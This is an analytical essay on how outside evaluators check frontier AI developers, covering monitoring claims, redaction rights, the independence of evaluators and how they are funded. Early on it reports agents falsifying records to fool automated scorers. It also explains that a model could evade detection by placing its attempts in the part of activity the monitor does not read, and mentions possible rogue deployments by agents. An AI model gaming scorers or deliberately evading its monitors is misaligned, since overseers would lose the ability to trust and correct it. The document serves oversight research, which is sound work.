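For the third claim, a developer might report that its monitoring system raised no alert that turned out to be genuine during three months of internal use, and conclude that no model attempted subversion in that time. An embedded evaluator can ask separately whether the monitoring covered all the activity, whether it would have detected an attempt, and whether staff judged the alerts correctly.

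To answer the first question, the evaluator could draw a random sample of agent runs from the company's computing records and check whether the monitor had read each one. The Hugging Face investigators did something similar with their 100 messages. To answer the second, the evaluator could plant disguised attempts and count how many the monitor flags. METR's pilot in March was a test of this kind. To answer the third, the evaluator could reread alerts that staff had dismissed. All three checks require access to internal records or live systems.

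Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor covers a share *c* = 0.9 of the activity and flags a share *d* = 0.8 of the planted attempts, and that staff recognise every genuine alert. The chance that a single real attempt comes to light is *c* × *d* = 0.72. If there were *k* independent attempts, the chance that all of them stayed hidden is

(1 − *cd*)ᵏ = 0.28ᵏ

| Real attempts | Chance that the developer noticed none |
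|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |

The clean record is good evidence against three or more attempts but poor evidence against one. The evaluator should therefore report that the test did not refute the claim, but that the evidence does not justify the word "never". To be 95% sure of noticing a single attempt, the developer would need to raise *c* × *d* to 0.95. A single confirmed attempt, however, would refute the claim.

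The calculation also assumes that attempts are spread evenly across the company's activity. If a model learned which tenth of that activity the monitor does not read, it could confine its attempts to it, and the developer would notice none of them. The evaluator therefore needs to know where the gaps are as well as how large they are. The planted attempts must also resemble real ones, which nobody can guarantee.

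Developers and evaluators may also disagree about what counts as subversion. In the July incident, some agents falsified parts of their records. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason was always to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. A developer could argue that this was cheating on a test, not an attack on human control. An evaluator could answer that humans use these records to supervise agents, whatever the agents intended. The two sides need to agree on a definition before they look at the evidence, because afterwards each has an obvious reason to favor a particular one.

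Claims make an evaluation more useful because they specify what result would count against the developer. But they also give the developer some control over what is evaluated, since an evaluator who only tests claims may never examine what the developer has chosen not to claim. Apollo's list of four reduces this problem for subversion but not for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which would need a similar list. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators start with three areas (monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on them, and model alignment) and eventually look more widely for problems nobody had thought to ask about.

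Apollo Research's four-month pilot inside OpenAI covers all four claims. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo's staff explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo considers essential. If they cannot test one of the claims properly, they can at least say so.

### Access that yields no evidence

The Hugging Face inquiry illustrates the warning in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The investigators had far more material than they could read and depended on an unreliable model to find out what was in it. More transcripts would not have solved that problem. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to an EconoTimes report citing TechCrunch. Repeatability is a particular weakness of embedded work because other researchers cannot easily rerun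 a test that depends on a company's private systems.

Apollo itself warns, similarly, that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo's claim-based method partly addresses Brookings' concern, because an evaluator who knows which claim is being tested knows which records to request. Publishing the method and the planted attempts, where safe, would let other evaluators repeat the test at another company.

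There is also some direct evidence that access helps evaluators. One person with three weeks inside Anthropic found vulnerabilities that the company's own staff had missed. This was one small pilot, and no outsider tried to find the same vulnerabilities for comparison, though a monitoring system that runs only inside the company is hard to attack from outside.

### Can an insider stay independent?

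Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to see its problems as the staff do. They depend on the staff's goodwill for explanations, and they learn secrets they can discuss only with people inside the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic, partly because of social ties between the two, and would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.

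The OpenAI inquiry is a mild example of how closeness might affect a report. OpenAI gave the investigators feedback that went beyond redactions, and they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their text in response. Those edits may well have improved the text, but readers cannot tell because they have only the final version. However, the investigators also listed what they had not been allowed to examine and explained at length why their analysis might be wrong, which suggests they had not adopted the company's interests. METR's disclosure in November that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence similarly suggests that METR remained independent.

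One way to keep evaluators from growing too sympathetic to the developer is to rotate the people while keeping the arrangement continuous. A team that stays for years will understand the company's systems better than one that stays for four months, but it will also form more friendships there. Using several organisations, as the letter calls for, also helps if they publish their disagreements, because an overly sympathetic team will then have to explain why another team reached a harsher conclusion from the same records.

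### Who can end the arrangement?

Gyges raises the most serious objection, which is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and concludes that the comparison with bank supervisors is badly misleading. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator after an unwelcome report. Amodei had promised "ongoing" access, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, called it "permanent", but neither word binds the company.

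Gyges is right that a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, while METR's comes from Anthropic's permission. METR's presence can still be useful, because a check can consist of finding things out and telling others, even without the power to stop anything. Amodei's description of the role includes verifying, reporting and helping with assessments, but no power to block a release. Evaluators in that role can find a faulty monitor and get it fixed, but they cannot be relied on in the most important case, when the company wants to go ahead and they think it should not.

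One of supporters' two main replies is that ending the arrangement would embarrass the developer. A developer that publicly invited evaluators and then sent them away after a bad report would have to explain why. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work would also make a quieter narrowing of access visible. This deterrent is weakest when a lot of money depends on a release, and a company could also let a fixed-term agreement expire.

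The other reply is to put the arrangement into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation in November. Companies that signed a White House accord have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that evaluators should eventually be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. Embedded evaluators would begin to resemble the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison if they had a legal right to stay and a public authority to report to. A law that required developers to host evaluators but let each company choose and replace them would answer only part of Gyges' objection.

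## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

Evaluators who work inside a developer, or test its unreleased models, learn many things that their contracts stop them from disclosing. Readers need to know the terms of those contracts to judge what a published evaluation leaves out. If a report contains no criticism of a company's monitoring, the evaluator may have found nothing wrong, or the company may have removed the criticism before publication.

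### The terms of a contract

A duty of confidentiality can cover the existence of an evaluation as well as its results. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and when. If such an evaluation ends without a report, the public may never learn that it took place.

A redaction right lets the developer remove information from an evaluator's report. How much power this gives the developer depends on what it may remove and who settles disagreements. EconoTimes reported that, under terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, the company can require METR to redact only certain predefined categories of sensitive information, but Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR's November assessment of Anthropic describes a wider right that covers any non-public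 information. METR began that work in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower terms, which may explain the difference. The wider right could cover almost everything an evaluator learns from special access, since the purpose of that access is to see non-public information.

A veto goes further and lets the developer stop a report or block one of its conclusions. Anthropic says it has no veto over METR's findings. OpenAI's legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to a veto. A broad redaction right can have a similar effect, since an evaluator who can state a conclusion but not the reasons for it will persuade few people who already doubted it.

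Evaluators can reduce this problem if they have the right to disclose that the developer redacted something. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online comment. The redacted material included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR now puts a redaction summary at the top of such reports.

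Some contracts also give the developer time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it, as OpenAI's principles for assessors do. For instance, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and described the system as it existed on and before 21 July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but that METR has not verified this. A delay like this protects people as long as it has a fixed end. Otherwise, a developer could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair.

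### A pilot that companies could leave silently

METR ran a pilot study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval.

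Until a company had approved the disclosure of any of its information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR revealing that it had left. METR acknowledged that the pilot was therefore not designed to provide robust accountability. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any others joined and left.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies join such an exercise and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave silently, the report covers eight companies, of which one has serious problems. Even if every statement in the report were accurate, readers would conclude that the rate is 12.5%, when it was 30% among the companies that joined.

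There is no sign that anything like this happened in the pilot. The four companies stayed even though METR concluded that agents inside them could plausibly start small rogue deployments. They may have accepted this conclusion more easily because it applied to all of them together. METR also let companies anonymise information about themselves and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. The report is therefore little help in working out which of the four has the weakest monitoring.

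METR also said that it objected to redactions only when they passed a "relatively high bar", and that it mentioned them in the report only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report did not note these removals. METR sometimes dropped a criticism of a company when it could not firmly defend the criticism and the point had little bearing on its main conclusions.

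Any careful author leaves out claims that are both weak and irrelevant, but METR said its need for good relationships with the companies also influenced what it left out. Only METR knows which claims those were. No redaction clause would fix this, because evaluators can censor themselves before the developer sees a draft. METR deserves credit for disclosing the influence, since a less scrupulous evaluator would probably not have mentioned it.

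### The assessment of research at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied employee surveys and data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

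Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

One important piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures:

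| Analysis of the index | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR said the figure may be lower with all developers' models because the scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

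METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

Readers can see the benchmark trend, including points for some unreleased models, and can dispute METR's analysis of it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

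The redactions probably matter less for the headline figure than for what people infer from it. A reader with only the public benchmark results would reach an estimate near 2 with a wide range, much like METR's own. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is more alarming than the estimate of the current speed, and readers have much less evidence to check it with. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

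Anthropic also influenced the report without redacting anything. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. METR disclosed this, but a table of redactions alone would not have revealed it, because there was no result to redact.

The two projects compare as follows:

| | Frontier Risk Report pilot | Assessment of Anthropic |
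|---|---|---|
| Developer's control over publication | No right to approve the public report, but a right to leave silently at an earlier stage | No control over METR's conclusions |
| What the developer could remove | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| Effect of the redactions, according to METR | None important to its conclusions, except where noted | Most of the most informative evidence removed |
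| What readers can check | METR's use of system cards and other public sources, and its tests of public models | The benchmark trend and METR's analysis of it |
| What readers cannot check | Whether another company left, and whether the companies described their internal monitoring accurately | The estimates of algorithmic progress, the analysis of bottlenecks, and much of the reasoning about AI's share |

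### The dispute over control

These terms result from bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because the companies were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), adds that negotiations involved editorial restrictions until October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators. OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Antonelli's *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (2026) reports that evaluators warned that such control could threaten the independence of their tests.

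Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. If newer evaluators still need approval, an evaluator's freedom to publish depends partly on its reputation. METR would embarrass a developer by publicly walking away from a contract, but a small university group that did the same might attract no attention, so it has less chance of negotiating good terms.

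### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry, argues for openness in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra starts by arguing that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Most of the companies' claims about these risks are also too imprecise to verify or disprove.

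Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verification. An accountant can certify a company's accounts in a few lines because accountants agree on what the figures mean and how to check them. Evaluators of loss-of-control risk have no such agreement, so a short verdict from them mostly conveys their own judgement. Cotra wants them to work more like scientists, who propose hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to rely on them to interpret difficult evidence correctly.

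Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress than its employees do, could help set safety standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

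METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks after the essay, supports the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A second group of experts might well reach a different conclusion from the same data, but no second group can see it. Brinsa gives another example. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research faster "by a factor of 2", but the private version of the same document, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher.

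Even incomplete evidence can help outsiders disagree with a company. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) had not seen the unredacted version of METR's assessment, but used the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to argue that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

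Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. The Hugging Face investigators described their methods in an appendix to their report but did not share their prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader of the report could interpret the findings about as well as its authors could.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says it withholds some information about its safety work because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Few people would object to withholding a working jailbreak or a model's advice on making a pathogen. An evaluator can usually report how often an attack succeeded without explaining how to carry it out.

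The second reason is more contentious. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. There is also a serious safety argument for the redactions. If AI development is already moving too quickly, as Anthropic's chief executive argues, publishing the methods that made one company faster could speed up the rest.

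This argument conflicts with Cotra's less than it first seems to. Cotra wants competitors to learn how a company monitors its agents or tests their alignment, which would make those competitors safer, while McCandlish does not want them to learn how Anthropic improves its models' capabilities. Evaluators can often separate the two kinds of information, so the case for publication is strong when they study monitoring. It is weaker when they study the speed of research, because the best evidence about speed may also show competitors how to speed up their own.

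But a company also has reasons for secrecy beyond these two. It can use the same redaction clause that protects an algorithm to hide an embarrassing delay or a pessimistic forecast, and outsiders cannot tell which it has done. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

### Partial solutions

A published table of what the developer withheld, like METR's, puts little burden on the developer and should be standard. It would be more informative if the evaluator could add the direction in which each item moved its conclusions. Readers who see only "We saw estimates of algorithmic progress" know that something is missing. Adding "these estimates raised our figure for the acceleration" would let them know how it affected the conclusion without revealing a number. Developers might object that competitors could learn something even from the direction, but competitors would learn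 much less from it than from the estimates themselves.

Another option is to give the full report to someone with authority over the company. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for direct access to the board, which can order changes that evaluators can only recommend. But board members have a duty to the company whose conduct is in question. A government body is more independent, but it needs staff who can understand the evidence and keep it secure. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, but the duty to publish covers only summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

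Confidential reports to boards and regulators would make developers more accountable, but would do little to solve the scientific problem that concerns Cotra. A regulator who reads an unredacted report still has to decide whether the evaluator interpreted the evidence well, and few people outside the developers could help without reading the report too. Developers could let a second evaluator, or a few academic researchers under the same duty of confidentiality, examine the evidence and publish whether they agree. Only a handful more people would learn the secrets, and readers would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

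Contracts could also give the final decision on redactions to a neutral person instead of the developer. This person would read the full text and decide whether a disputed passage contains a trade secret. Contracts could also set a date after which the developer must either justify keeping a passage secret or allow its release. Research methods lose commercial value as competitors catch up, so some of the evidence that Anthropic withheld in November 2026 may be harmless to release a year later. That would be too late to influence decisions about the models METR studied, but other researchers could use the evidence to check METR's judgment of it.

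## Who pays evaluators, and does payment bias the findings?

An evaluator that is free to publish anything may still soften a report if its income depends on the developer. Third-party evaluators get money from developers, donors, governments and, occasionally, funds that several parties pay into. Developers also give them free access to models, which can be worth as much as a fee.

### Fees from the developer

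OpenAI pays its outside assessors in cash, credits for its models, or both, and states that no payment depends on the result. This policy rules out paying for a favourable finding, but an assessor with salaries to pay may still worry about losing the next contract.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves much more money. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet.

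Anthropic deserves credit for pointing out the weakness itself. But METR already works without developers' fees, so Anthropic did have an alternative, at least on a small scale. Donors would probably not provide hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues help clients adopt.

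*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud when acting on them might have meant losing a valuable client. Accenture's position differs in that much of its Claude business comes from companies other than the one it evaluates, but a bad finding could still reduce its sales.

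Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Because Accenture does not depend on Claude alone, it can more easily risk offending Anthropic, but it also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's main competitor.

### When the developer buys the test

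Developers also pay outsiders to write tests. The Stack described an Anthropic programme in which successful applicants would spend a few weeks on a pilot. Anthropic would then expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished evaluation. Applicants could also distribute or sell their work elsewhere, so more people could use the test. But a developer that commissions a test may see the questions, and sometimes the answers.

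In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support only after this announcement.

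OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Its contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI so it could check the company's results.

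There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved only about 10% of the problems. This score is hard to compare with OpenAI's because OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. Epoch AI still published the lower score, so the funding does not seem to have led it to hide a result awkward for OpenAI.

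The damage came from the secrecy, because for about six weeks readers took FrontierMath for a neutral test although one competitor owned the questions. A developer can also benefit from the answers without training on them, for instance by comparing several versions of a model on the problems and announcing the best score. If Epoch AI had disclosed the funding in November, readers could have taken this into account, and mathematicians who objected could have declined to contribute.

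### An experiment with pollution auditors

The FrontierMath case cannot show how an evaluator would have behaved with different funding. The best causal evidence on that question comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat that had to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system for two years and left the others under the usual one.

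| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the plant and auditor agreed | Fixed, and high enough to cover a proper audit |
| Checks on the auditor | No systematic checks | Engineers measured again after a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year for more accurate auditors |

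To test the auditors' honesty, the researchers had independent engineers measure pollution at plants in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so a few dishonest firms cannot account for all the false reports.

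The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and whether anyone checked the work, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of payment. An evaluation fund that copied only the central pool might not produce the same improvement.

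### Does the result carry over to AI?

Developers, like the Gujarat plants, usually choose their evaluators and can replace one who causes trouble. This probably pushes findings in the developer's favour, but there is no reason to expect as large an effect as in Gujarat. METR and Apollo Research publish under their own names and would lose much of their influence if readers caught them falsifying results. Many of the Gujarat auditors also worked for fees too low to cover a proper audit, which Accenture is unlikely to do.

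The random checks would be harder to copy. A simple calculation shows why they matter. Suppose a falsely favourable report brings an evaluator extra business worth *g*. With probability *q*, someone discovers that the report is false, which costs the evaluator *L*. Lying does not pay if

*qL* > *g*

If checkers examine one report in five and always recognise a false one, *q* is 0.2 and the penalty must be more than five times the gain. If they recognise only half of the false reports they examine, *q* falls to 0.1 and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain.

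A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test or try a jailbreak again, at least while the same version of the model is available, just as engineers can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. But no instrument can measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If two evaluators disagree about that, each may have an honest explanation, so *q* could be close to zero. Paying evaluators from a central pool would still remove one reason to favour the developer, but random checks would do little to keep them honest on the questions that worry METR and Apollo most.

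The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish the plants. Without that, honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

Some of the reform would be easy to adopt. A developer could agree on a list of qualified evaluators and let someone else pick one at random for each model. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests that have clear answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for the profession as a whole. They want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

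### Free tokens and access

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that an evaluator that takes millions of dollars' worth of them is not financially independent.

The objection is weaker for tokens that METR uses to test the developer's own model. METR cannot evaluate a model without running it, and if it had to pay for the tokens, its funders' money would go to the company under evaluation. The objection is stronger for tokens used in research and engineering, which METR would otherwise have to buy or do without. The amounts can be large, since METR's normal use was heavy enough to hide the theft of about $600,000 in credits in March 2026. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing the value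 of the tokens it gets from each developer for each use.

Early access to a model may be worth more to an evaluator than tokens, because only the developer can supply it. METR took no fees, but its need for good relationships still affected what it left out of its report on four developers' internal models. Different funding would not have solved this problem, because a developer can refuse access no matter who pays the evaluator's staff.

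Such dependence does not always produce a mild report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its newer arrangement with METR. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR writes whatever Anthropic wants, although one critical review cannot show that METR is never too gentle.

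### Donations and public money

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. METR says independent funding has let it choose the research it considers most promising.

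Donors have interests too. Gyges' main example is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Gyges describes as the largest source of charitable money for work on AI. Its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR emerged. Gyges reports that METR later received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

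The donation rule on METR's website covers employees of AI developers but does not mention investors in those companies. An investor can gain far more than an employee from a favourable report. Still, an indirect grant from someone who owns shares in Anthropic is a much weaker influence than a contract that Anthropic can cancel. METR's website does not list how much each supporter gives, so readers cannot judge how much METR depends on any one of them.

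Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale they think necessary. Donors also influence which harms evaluators study. A foundation that worries about loss of control may pay for tests of sabotage but not for tests of discrimination.

Governments pay for their own evaluators, such as the staff of the AI Security Institute, and sometimes support private ones. The Institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Taxpayers do not profit directly from a developer's good result, and a government can fund work that no company or foundation wants to fund. But ministers can cut an evaluator's budget or change its focus, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may prefer to avoid embarrassing them.

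### A common fund

A pooled fund lets developers pay for evaluation without each hiring its own evaluator. The closest existing example is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic partners launched in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran it at first. The fund makes research grants, including for new ways to evaluate models. It does not send evaluators to a particular developer before a release, so the commercial tie between developers and their assessors remains. It is also much smaller than the Accenture deal, in which Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year.

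Koivula and Tlaie want to build something larger, modeled on the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection associations. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. Its successors now inspect products including cars and medical devices.

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each leading AI company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the average audit fee of a large American company. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate those who worked with only one company.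 Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Under this plan, as in the Gujarat reform, the developer neither chooses the evaluator nor pays it directly. The formula, based on capital spending, is less convincing. A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, so it could train a frontier model and contribute almost nothing. A charge based on all spending on computing power, rented or owned, would be harder to avoid.

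The historical comparison also omits that the boiler owners insured one another, so each had a financial reason to want the others' boilers properly inspected. AI developers do not pay for one another's accidents. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer evaluated companies lower premiums, but they acknowledge that the possible harms from AI are so large and closely connected that they are hard to insure. Without such an incentive, a company could refuse to join the fund, or leave after a bad report.

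A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but any central fund would make evaluators dependent on the people who run it. An evaluator that lives on the fund's grants could lose all its income by offending them, rather than one paying client out of five. If companies dominated the fund's board, together they would have more control than any one of them has now. The fund would therefore need published rules for choosing evaluators, preferably with the lottery used in Gujarat.

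### How much money from one client is too much?

Until such a fund exists, rules can limit how dependent evaluators become. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, which would prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which these rules could bind.

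Disclosing payments leaves open how much financial dependence on a client is acceptable. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, an audit firm needs extra safeguards if a listed company it audits provides more than 15% of its total fees for two years in a row. These include disclosure and a review of the audit by an outside accountant. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client.

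Suppose an invented evaluator has a cash income of $20 million a year and also receives tokens worth $5 million from Developer A.

| Source | Cash | Share of cash income | Share if tokens count as income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $2 million | 10% | 28% |
| Developer B | $1 million | 5% | 4% |
| Donations | $13 million | 65% | 52% |
| Government contracts | $4 million | 20% | 16% |

If only cash counts, the evaluator is within a 15% limit for both developers. If tokens count at full price, Developer A's share is almost twice the limit. The evaluator would exceed the limit once A's tokens were worth more than about $1.2 million. Full price may overstate the benefit, because an evaluator that had to pay for tokens would probably use fewer. A rule for AI evaluators would have to specify how to value tokens. Otherwise, a developer could replace its fees with tokens and leave the evaluator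 just as dependent.

The other rules would also require this evaluator to disclose the figures in the table and accept the same terms from both developers. If its lead researcher had left Developer A eight months earlier and the cooling-off period were a year, someone else would have to lead the evaluation of A's next model for another four months.

Specialist evaluators would find it difficult to meet a strict 15% limit on the share of income from any one client. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay. With five clients, fees could provide at most 75% of its income. Most specialists would therefore have to find donors, public contracts or customers outside frontier AI.

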